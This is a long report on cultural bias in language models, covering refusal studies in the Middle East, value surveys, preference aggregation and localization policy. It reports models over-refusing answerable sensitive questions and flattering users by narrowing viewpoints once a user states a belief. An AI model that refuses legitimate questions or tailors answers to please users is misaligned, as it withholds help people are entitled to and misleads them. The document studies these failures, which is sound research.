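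This was a stress test with a deliberately one-sided signal, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims. It still suggests why a model might not change its advice when a user explains that her family decides such things together. Brief training on recognising the two views restored much of the models' lost ability to follow instructions, while their default answers mostly stayed the same.

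Adding more local text to pretraining may not change any of this, because post-training comes afterwards. Further training in the local language does not guarantee a change either. Nguyen and Ahmad found that AceGPT, the Arabic model that refused to answer questions on national pride, did not move towards Arab values, even when they interpreted its results generously.

### Answers that models withhold

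A model that refuses a question may still contain a fitting answer. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) looked for such cases in 26 models and 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They used 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, a regional poll, to compare the models with 1.53 million human responses. They classed 47 questions as benign, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive questions covered subjects that Western safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

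Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow requests, refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the benign ones, an excess refusal of 11.5 points. The excess varied widely between models and did not depend on their size. It was highest, at 37.6 points, for ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, so an Arabic focus did not prevent excess refusal.

GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones, and its answers to the sensitive questions were the closest to public opinion. Post-training therefore doesn't have to produce high refusal rates, which result from how some developers train their models.

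When people checked 500 responses that an AI judge had labelled as refusals, 27 per cent contained an answer, often a number after a long disclaimer. Correcting for these errors lowered the average excess across all 26 models, including those with little post-training, from 7.3 to 6.2 points. The pattern remains, but figures for individual models are less certain.

To see what a refusing model might have answered, the researchers read the probabilities it gave to the answer options at the moment it refused. They scored both these withheld answers and the freely given ones by their closeness to the country's average:

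closeness = 1 − |model's answer − country's average| / length of the scale

If a country averages 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model's answer is 6, the closeness is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. On the sensitive questions, closeness averaged 0.718 for the withheld answers and 0.690 for the freely given ones. The withheld answers were closer in 19 of the 23 models with post-training.

The advantage of 0.028 is modest, equal to a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and it comes from 29 questions. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average closeness disappeared, although the withheld answers still matched the spread of public opinion slightly better. Reversing the labels on the answer options also changed one model's closeness score by 0.147 per question on average, so a withheld answer to any single question means little.

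The withheld answers also matched the majority view in the country named in the prompt only slightly better than they matched majority views elsewhere in the region. They were closer to a general guess about the Middle East than to knowledge of Egypt or Jordan.

Evidence from training strengthens the case for suppression. In OLMo, a family of open models, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9 to 19 to 36 per cent over three successive stages of post-training. The closeness of the answers the model did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there. The later stages therefore made the model refuse more often without making its answers worse.

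### Two failures with different remedies

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish suppression, in which a model has a fitting answer but refuses to give it, from representational bias, in which it answers freely but gets the country's views wrong. They classed 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as suppression and 9 as representational bias. The models handled the other 9 reasonably well.

More local data would do little to fix suppression, because the model already has a fitting answer. The developer would have to change the examples and preferences that teach the model to refuse. Changing these would not fix representational bias, since the model isn't refusing. It needs data that better reflect the society, which regional builders want to supply. A developer that confuses the two failures could spend a year collecting Arabic text for a model that still refuses, or relax a model's refusals and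 get more wrong answers.

To test this distinction, the researchers asked models what an average person in the country would say, instead of telling them to answer as a citizen. The models refused less often, and their answers were closer to the survey average. The answers they still withheld were less accurate than those they gave, as would be expected if the new prompt had already drawn out the more accurate ones. However, the two prompts are not quite equivalent, because what an average person would say is a fact about public opinion, which a model can report without taking a side. The models' answers also varied less under the new prompt, so they represented disagreement within each country less well.

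The two failures, suppression and bias, are less clearly separated by subject. Freely given answers had the same average closeness, 0.58, on homosexuality and gender equality, although Zahraei and colleagues present the first subject as typical of suppression and the second as typical of bias. The difference was that the models refused questions on homosexuality more often, at 42 per cent against 22 per cent, so some questions may need both remedies.

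Asking in the local language did not help with either failure. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered closeness by 0.05 on average. In Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 per cent of questions, compared with 46.5 per cent in English, although people in those countries differ much more than the models' answers suggest.

The arranged-marriage case looks more like representational bias, because chatbots readily advise on whether to accept a match and the problem is the content of their advice. Suppression is more likely to affect a user in Amman who wants to discuss her religion's teachings on homosexuality and gets a disclaimer.

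### Rules written within one culture

Some developers write down the values they want a model to have. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, these written principles are called a constitution. The model drafts answers, criticises and revises them using the principles, and learns from the revised versions. An AI judge then compares further answers by the same principles, and its choices serve as the reward. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out that written principles have an advantage over ordinary preference data because people can read them, cite them and argue with them. They also warn that a national model without its own constitution may end up with the norms of the leading AI companies.

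A constitution written by people from one tradition can still be culturally narrow. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree strongly about them. The model answered each question five times, and Pourdavood compared its answers with averages from 90 countries. They were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked 14th in similarity, and Libya ranked last.

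On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while national averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02. Pourdavood suggests that principles such as choosing the "least discriminatory" response, or the one that most supports equality, push a model to the end of the scale.

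That result is not very surprising, because a country's average almost never reaches the end of a scale. Anyone who answers 10 is beyond every national average, and in a country that averages 9.02, many people must have answered 10. Claude's answers resemble those of a consistent liberal individual more than those of any population. Its lack of variation is more informative than its extreme answers, since it gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions.

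Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his 19-year-old son has told him he is gay. The model received each request once with no country named and once for each of 12 countries, with an added sentence saying the user was writing from there. Another Claude model then placed the advice on the survey's scale. Naming the country usually made no difference to the position the advice implied, which stayed the same in three quarters of the comparisons. When it did change, it moved towards the country's average 60 per cent of the time. Only 3.5 per cent of replies left the matter to the user's own culture or values, and 80 per cent of those on gender and family gave a clear recommendation.

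Jeripity Venkata's audit found a stronger effect. Advice became noticeably less individualist when the prompt named a country outside the United States. The two studies used different dilemmas and mostly different models. The audit's dilemmas about careers and ageing parents also leave more room for compromise than a question about whether a military takeover is ever justified. A model may adapt its advice on family duties without changing its answers on equality and democracy.

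Pourdavood acknowledges that the experiment can't isolate the constitution's effect, since pretraining and human feedback could produce the same profile. To isolate it, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in their constitutions. The experiment also used only 2025 models, Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, and only one wording of each request for advice, and "I'm writing to you from Egypt" gives a model little information. A person checked 40 of the 715 ratings of advice and agreed closely with the AI rater, but the person and the AI may share a Western view of what counts as neutral.

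### Whether safety and cultural sensitivity conflict

If safety training always made models less sensitive to other cultures, the models that best resist misuse should be the least culturally aware. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, measured both in ten countries, including the United States, Germany, India, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. For each country, they wrote 450 prompts that try to trick a model into helping with harm, such as a locally common fraud, and 100 everyday requests that each contain a hidden cultural mistake. In one Turkish request, the user plans to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. Two native speakers per country helped select the material. A model passed a cultural test if it pointed out the mistake without being asked.

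| Model | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Cultural problems noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did well at both resisting misuse and noticing local customs, so the two are compatible. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most cultural problems despite much weaker resistance to misuse. Across all ten leading models, the safer ones tended to be more culturally aware, but three open-weight models accounted for most of the pattern. Among the other seven, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance, though seven models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

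The leading models detected 69.5 per cent of the cultural problems in American requests, but only 38.5 per cent in Turkish ones and 37.7 per cent in Indian ones. Lack of knowledge was only part of the reason. When the researchers raised the cultural issue directly, models identified it 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when it was a detail in a longer request.

Most of the 27 local models did worse, detecting fewer than 15 per cent of the problems, and several detected none. Some seemed safe because few harmful prompts succeeded, but they often produced irrelevant or incoherent text instead of a refusal. A government looking only at this success rate could mistake a model that can't interpret its users' prompts for a safe one.

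These tests cover etiquette, taboos and local law more than contested values. A model that warns a user about wasting bread in Türkiye may still give her marriage advice based on American values. Choi and colleagues also used one language per country, so India's low score partly reflects how well models handle Hindi.

### Refusals that developers intend

Some refusals are deliberate and defensible. Libyans rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 1.1 out of 10 on average. A model that reflected this view when a gay teenager in Tripoli asked for help would score well on closeness to local opinion but could do serious harm. Where local opinion conflicts with human rights, a developer may want its model to differ from the survey. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express the views in their surveys.

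This defence works better for some refusals than for others. Egyptians rate the justifiability of terrorism at 1.1 out of 10, yet two models refused to answer that question as an Egyptian. The answer was that terrorism is wrong, so nobody needed protection from it. The models evidently reacted to the subject rather than the answer. It is also hard to see whom a model protects by refusing to report what most Libyans think, since it can describe an opinion without endorsing it. Some deliberate refusals, such as refusals to criticise a government, may protect the powerful more than the user.

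Pourdavood describes two ways to judge advice that is the same everywhere. A universalist sees the sameness as a strength, because a woman in Dhaka has the same claim to equality as a woman in Stockholm, while a pluralist thinks it ignores the circumstances in which she has to act. The two views are easier to combine in advice than in survey answers. A chatbot can tell the father to support his son wherever he lives, but where gay sex is a crime, it should also warn him about the police and discuss which relatives it is safe to tell.

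One can test whether a value is deliberate by asking whether the developer would state it as a rule and defend it to the people it affects. A company could do that for a refusal to justify wife-beating. It would struggle to defend a rule that adults should give little weight to their parents' views on marriage, and probably no company has written one. A model can still learn to advise as if the rule existed, from example answers and ratings by people who weren't thinking about users in Hyderabad.

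## Which values a corrected model should express

If a developer removed a model's unwritten rule that adults should give little weight to their parents' views on marriage, the developer would still have to decide what the model should say instead. People in Hyderabad disagree about arranged matches, sometimes within one family. More data from India can show what different Indians prefer, but it can't determine which of their views the model should express.

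### Why one pool of ratings gives one answer

Take the earlier example of a user who is struggling with a loss and could receive either a secular or a religious consolation. Suppose that secular raters choose the secular reply 90 per cent of the time and religious raters choose it 20 per cent of the time. Secular raters supply 70 per cent of the ratings. The Bradley–Terry model then gives:

pooled rate = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

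reward gap = ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.80

A chatbot that always gives the reply with the higher reward will give everyone the secular reply, including people who would choose the religious one four times out of five.

Now suppose the product spreads abroad and religious raters supply 60 per cent of the ratings. The pooled rate falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, the reward gap becomes −0.08, and everyone gets the religious reply. Users would notice no change until religious raters supplied more than 57 per cent of the ratings, when the reply would switch.

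Real training is less abrupt because it penalises moving away from the starting model. If the model first gave both replies equally often and β were 10, the share of religious replies would rise from almost nothing to 69 per cent. But the reply a person got would still depend on chance, not on who was asking.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) says that the reward model in such a case represents a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. With the larger religious group, this mythical user is almost indifferent between the two replies, although both groups of real raters have strong preferences.

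The problem arises because the training data don't record who the raters are. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan and Laidlaw (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the data, such as the rater's religion. They proved that standard preference training combines the preferences of people with different hidden contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option ranked below it.

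The Borda count can favour a compromise. Suppose five raters rank three pieces of advice about a match: refuse, meet again or accept. Three raters rank them in that order. The other two put "meet again" first, "accept" second and "refuse" last. "Meet again" wins with 7 points, against 6 for "refuse" and 2 for "accept", even though most raters would rather the user refused.

It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and Laidlaw point out. If the three raters who favour refusal pretend to prefer "accept" to "meet again", the scores become 6 for "refuse", 5 for "accept" and 4 for "meet again", and their favourite wins. In a deployed product, an organised group could do this by giving a thumbs-down to every moderate reply.

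One proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A developer can then see, for example, that a religious consolation pleases some people very much and others hardly at all, but still has to decide what to do about that difference.

Training can also erase some disagreements within a single country. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of Malaysia, describes a question with two acceptable answers: 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined and Malaysia came into being. If a developer trains a model on whichever year gets more votes, the model learns to treat the other year as worse, although people who gave different answers may have had different events in mind. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), choices between two replies don't show people's reasons or how strongly they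 feel. They also don't show whether someone is expressing a personal taste or a view about what would be good for the public.

### Other rules for combining preferences

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and offers several alternatives to choosing the most popular reply. The table applies four rules to the original pool of 70 per cent secular and 30 per cent religious raters. The last three columns give the chance that a person receives the reply they would have chosen.

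| Rule | Secular replies | Secular people | Religious people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | 100% | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Follow the groups' sizes | 70% | 66% | 38% | 58% |
| Do the best for the worse-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer each group separately | 100% for secular people, 0% for religious people | 90% | 80% | 87% |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates the choice between maximising the average and protecting the worse-off group to an old dispute in political philosophy. Utilitarians such as John Harsanyi favoured the highest total welfare, while John Rawls put the worst-off first. In the table, protecting religious people raises their figure by 30 points and lowers the figure for secular people by 40. Collecting more ratings would make these numbers more precise but wouldn't determine whether the trade-off is fair.

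Before training, a developer with a limited budget for ratings must also choose whose ratings to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes weights that give a chosen group priority when developers collect feedback. A company could use them to collect more ratings in Nigeria than would be proportional to its number of users there.

Answering each group separately gives both the best result, but it requires identifying which group a user belongs to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that sort raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices and then train a reward model for each group. Other methods treat each user as a mixture of several common types and estimate the mixture from a few of their choices.

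A few reward models cannot represent every view, however. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) shows that developers can guarantee one form of proportional representation if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and people like an option less the farther it is from their favourite. Advice that ranges from obeying one's parents to ignoring them may fit on such a line, but replies that differ in faith, warmth and frankness probably don't. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that developers had not yet applied methods from social choice theory to any widely available model.

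### Asking the public for rules

Developers can also ask people to help write a model's principles instead of rating its replies. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that had broad support, a method called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and performed about as well on other tests.

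The exercise gave the public more influence, but it did little about cultural narrowness because all the participants were American. Selecting principles with broad support also removes the ones people disagree about. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against assuming that a collective constitution preserves disagreement. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that nobody had directly tested whether Collective Constitutional AI made a model represent more points of view.

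In August 2025 OpenAI reported on an exercise it calls collective alignment, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked model replies to contested requests. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it revised some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. Spreading a thousand participants over several countries leaves few from each, so the exercise could reveal widely shared objections more easily than specifically Nigerian or Indian ones.

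### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer also has to decide how a model should behave when people's preferences conflict, whatever rule it uses to weigh them. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. A model asked about an arranged marriage could present the range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of political views that a public finds acceptable. It could instead follow a view that the user has stated (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people in some population would (distributional pluralism).

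#### Presenting the range of views

Presenting the range of reasonable answers suits people who want advice and haven't made up their minds. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of this range a reply covers. They asked 1,208 Americans for their views on three questions each, from a set of 60 on politics, religion, family and other subjects. Participants rated how well replies from eight models represented their view. They also voted on statements by other participants, and the researchers used these votes to group people by viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate the reply at least 4 out of 5 on average.

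coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, participants held six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33, although about two thirds of participants held one of those two views.

The eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, had an average coverage score of 0.39. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would have raised the score to only 0.69. Many Americans therefore did not find their views in the replies of American and Chinese models. Wu and Bodhwani found no study up to October 2026 that measured coverage separately by country, so it is unknown how well a reply about arranged marriage covers the views of Indians.

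Some of the variety that post-training seems to remove may survive within individual replies. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that post-trained models tend to give longer replies that combine several answers a base model would give in separate replies. Counting only how often replies differ from one another would miss this.

A high coverage score can also be misleading, because a model can raise it by listing every position it can generate, including some that hardly anyone holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also measuring the share of listed views that real people support. Giving weak and strong positions equal space can create a false balance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective can lower another group's approval of the reply, and that long replies are harder to read.

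Flattery is a further problem because models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. A user who mentions disliking the match may therefore hear less of the aunt's case, even if they asked in order to understand it.

#### Matching a population

Matching a population's answers is useful for simulating a survey or testing a questionnaire before using it. Researchers measure the match by the distance between the two distributions of answers, such as the Jensen–Shannon distance. Matching is a poor way to give advice, because two people with the same problem could get opposite recommendations by chance. If one person in ten thought it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, a perfectly matched model would express that view in one reply out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population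 a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match.

A model can match the views of a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and option A is chosen by 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right, but is wrong by 60 points about each group. If the groups were Indian men and women, a developer that checked only the national figure would miss these errors.

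Training a model on survey data can also reduce the variety of its answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then gave the models descriptions of people, such as a teacher from China, and had them answer as those people. Training brought the answers up to 12 points closer to those of real respondents on a 100-point scale. But the score for how much answers differed between countries, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 across the models, fell below 11 for all six. Among real respondents it was 37.9.

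The measure of closeness helps explain this result. On a question about attending religious services, 39 per cent of people chose the most popular of seven options. Always guessing that option is right 39 per cent of the time, while guessing in proportion to people's real answers is right less often. A model trained to guess individual answers as accurately as possible will therefore favour the most popular answer. This may be reasonable for predicting one person's answer, but the model will poorly represent the range of answers across a country.

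#### Following a stated view

Steerable pluralism suits a user who knows what they want, such as a devout person who asks for advice consistent with their faith. The measure is whether the instruction brings the model closer to people who hold that view:

improvement = distance before the instruction − distance after it

Changing the model's answers is not enough, because they could move towards a stereotype. Developers also have to decide which views a user may ask for. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude some, such as hate speech, but want models to follow many views within an acceptable range.

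### How well models follow a named culture

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages and collected 332,640 answers. Telling a model which culture to answer for improved the match between its answers and those of people from that culture more than prompting it in their language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt.

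The adjustments were limited, and whatever the prompt, the models remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. A user who writes in Telugu without mentioning a culture may therefore get less adapted answers than one who writes in English and mentions one.

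In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The survey scores a country on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They added up the differences between each model's scores and a country's real scores, first with no culture named and then after telling the model to answer for that country.

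When the prompt named no culture, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven models but increased it by 27 per cent for Llama 3.1. The results also varied by country.

| Country named | Change in distance, all eight models |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
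| France | +13.6% |

When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones. GPT-5's answers were 159 points from the French scores and 75 from the American ones. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that American culture dominates how the models represent the West. If so, models may serve even some WEIRD societies poorly by treating them as versions of the United States.

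The exact percentages may be unreliable. Answers to 10 of the 24 questions hardly varied between models or countries, so one or two questions account for most of the difference on each dimension. The researchers also sampled only 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and country.

Cultural prompting can bring a model closer to each country and still misrepresent how much countries differ. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries, and compared the results for real people with those for models answering in their place. A figure of 100 per cent means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. When four models were told only the respondent's country, the figure ranged from 184 to 501 per cent, greatly exaggerating national differences. With long personal descriptions,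 it fell to between 14 and 59 per cent.

The detailed descriptions usually brought the models closer to each country's real answers, but they also made the countries too similar. For Qwen3.5-27B, they cut the average divergence from the real answers on World Values Survey questions from 0.247 to 0.085, while the differences between countries fell from 439 per cent of their real size to 27 per cent. The countries may have come out too similar partly because the researchers drew the beliefs and lifestyles in the descriptions from the same list for every country.

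Naming a country is therefore a poor way to tell a model which values to express. A user's own statement, such as "my parents' opinion matters to me, but I don't want to be rushed", gives the model something more specific to follow.

### Whether a national average is the right target

Most studies of cultural narrowness compare a model with countries, so correction can easily come to mean moving the model towards a national average. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested how much national averages leave out. They put the European Social Survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and used the answers of 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. They scored closeness much as Zahraei and colleagues did, but compared each model with individual people instead of a country's average,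 and divided the difference by the number of answer options. Neighbouring answers on a five-option question therefore score 0.8.

The models were closer to people who were richer, better educated, less religious and more interested in politics. Among religious groups, they were closest to Protestants and furthest from Muslims, with a gap of 0.051. The gap between people who were most and least comfortable with their household income was 0.039, and the gap between women and men was about 0.01. The largest gap was between countries. The models were 0.090 closer to people in Sweden than to people in Bulgaria, which equals a little under half a step on a five-option question, averaged over all the questions.

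Differences in population make-up did not explain the national gaps. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to have roughly the same mix of age, education, income, religion and other characteristics, the gaps hardly shrank. A Bulgarian and a Swede who were similar in these respects still tended to differ in how close their values were to the models'.

Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation in people's closeness to a model, and the 15 personal characteristics together explained about as much or less. Country and characteristics combined explained 28 to 43 per cent, which leaves more than half unexplained for every model. Some of that is noise in survey answers, but much of it is probably disagreement between people from the same country with the same characteristics. A developer that knew a user's country, age, income and religion would still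 often misjudge what that user valued.

The importance of country also depended on the questions. Country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models on 21 items about personal values, in which respondents say whether they are like a person described. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to broader opinion questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. If that is right, nationality predicts what someone thinks of the European Union better than it predicts how much they value tradition, and the value they place on tradition matters more for advice about marriage.

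A model can get a high closeness score by avoiding strong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, and often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The study also covers only Europe and Israel, so differences within India or Nigeria could be larger or smaller. It leaves out eight questions that at least one model refused to answer, most of them about controversial subjects or particular institutions.

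Average closeness can also make a model look adapted to a country when it isn't. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that none of their three models fitted the population of its home country best. They attribute this mainly to how much opinions vary within a country, since models are worse at matching divided populations, such as those of Slovakia and the United States.

A national average is therefore useful for detecting a model's lean, but it is a poor target for the model's advice. Moving a model's values from the American average to the Indian average would help users near the Indian average. It would do less for an Indian atheist or a Muslim in Hyderabad, and could make the advice worse for the woman who wants help refusing a match.

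### Human rights and local values

Some local values conflict with human rights, so bringing a model closer to a population's values might also make it more willing to excuse abuse. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* using five models and questions from the World Values Survey. They first measured how strongly a model's fit with a country was related to five characteristics, such as whether the country is Western or democratic. Three AI judges then decided whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters.

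The table scores Western lean from −1 to 1, and a higher figure means that a model's answers fit Western countries better than other countries. The remaining columns give the share of answers that the judges considered violations.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
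| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights, but that figure compares them with GPT-4. Compared with GPT-3.5, which leaned most towards the West, Qwen was only 0.1 points worse under the Universal Declaration, and both models did better under the Southeast Asian declaration. GPT-4 had the fewest violations under all four documents, but it was also the most capable of these models, so its result may have little to do with its Western lean.

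Some of the violations are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" when asked how often officials in the country prevented opposition candidates from running. The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although a person can report an abuse without approving of it. Other cases are clearer. Llama-3 and BLOOM both agreed that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man", so a model's Western lean did not reliably prevent such answers.

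The study is weak evidence that reducing cultural narrowness makes models less respectful of rights, but it does show that cultural narrowness and respect for rights need separate tests. A developer that trained a model on Indian or Nigerian data could measure how well it matches local opinion and how well it respects rights, and reject a version that improved on the first but got worse on the second.

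#### The universalist case

Universalists argue that a right protects a person against her own community, so the community's approval cannot decide whether she has it. In Tajikistan, only 23 per cent of survey respondents said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. A model that followed local opinion there would be least helpful to a woman whose husband beats her. Differences within countries strengthen this argument, because the people who most need protection are often a minority whose views do not show up in a national average.

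Localists can accept this and still object when models go beyond these standards. No declaration says that a job abroad should come before ageing parents, yet a model can give that advice as confidently as it condemns violence. Localists also question who wrote the standards. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, European powers still ruled most of Africa. The African charter, which African governments adopted in 1981, lists duties as well as rights, including a duty to respect one's parents and support them in need. A chatbot that treats an African eldest child's sense of duty as a problem to overcome contradicts that charter.

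#### The localist case

Localists argue that a society's members understand its customs, and the consequences of breaking them, better than a developer abroad does. Someone in Hyderabad who refuses a marriage match may depend on the relatives who proposed it for housing, work or childcare. Advice to put oneself first can harm that person even if it is sound for someone with savings and their own flat. Wightman and colleagues' results support part of this argument, because the models' values were closest to those of people who were already comfortable.

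Universalists reply that "the society's values" often means the values of those with the power to speak for it. An aunt who knows the customs well may still want something her niece doesn't. They also point out that the regional charters share the Universal Declaration's commitment to dignity and equality, so the basic principles are no longer only Western. They think the consequences someone would face locally should affect how a chatbot helps them use a right, as in the advice to the father of the gay son, but not whether they have that right.

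The two sides disagree less about the arranged match than their general arguments suggest. The Universal Declaration requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses. If the family is forcing the marriage, a model should say that this is wrong and help the user find safety, whether the user lives in Hyderabad or Ohio. If the user is free to refuse, the Declaration doesn't address whether to meet the person again, and the model needn't assume either an American or an average Indian answer. It can ask whether the user feels able to say no and how much the family's opinion matters to them, and advise them accordingly.

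## Who decides what gets corrected

Whoever controls a chatbot's rules and training text determines whether it asks the user in Hyderabad those questions or simply tells them to refuse. The developer writes the rules. Governments can bargain with the developer, pass laws that bind it, or control the press whose articles its models learn from. Raters, local communities and users have some influence too, though usually less.

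### What OpenAI lets a local version change

OpenAI published its rules for localization on 6 February 2026. Some apply to every deployment, including those it arranges with governments. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also will not let anyone use the models to manipulate people, undermine their autonomy or erode their participation in civic life.

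Other rules apply only when OpenAI provides a product directly to consumers, as with ChatGPT. A local version of such a product may change the language or tone of a reply, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law forces OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI must tell the user in the reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI promises to be equally open about anything it adds.

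These rules are clear about facts but much less clear about advice. Neither "Meet a few more times and talk to an aunt you trust" nor "it is your life" is a fact. If such advice counts as substance, a local version of ChatGPT isn't allowed to change it, and localization can do little about cultural narrowness. If it doesn't, OpenAI can adapt the advice to Indian families, but a government could also ask for advice that suits its own interests. OpenAI says in the same document that a locally relevant model should reflect "cultural norms and values", which suggests OpenAI wants some room to adapt.

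Other companies have made more general commitments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* notes that Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed and that xAI, which makes Grok, aims to give users as much control as possible. Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution both mention human rights. But a user in Bangkok can't tell from a commitment to human rights what happens when Thai law conflicts with those rights, and the Board found it unclear how AI companies resolve such conflicts.

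OpenAI's staff enforce its rules, and people abroad cannot vote them out. A foreign user who objects can complain, stop using the product, or hope for bad publicity. A foreign government has more bargaining power than a user because it can make larger offers and more serious threats.

### The planned Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published its rules, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) described a project that would test them. People familiar with the project told the news outlet Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT adapted to the language, political outlook and speech restrictions of the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped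 the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's.

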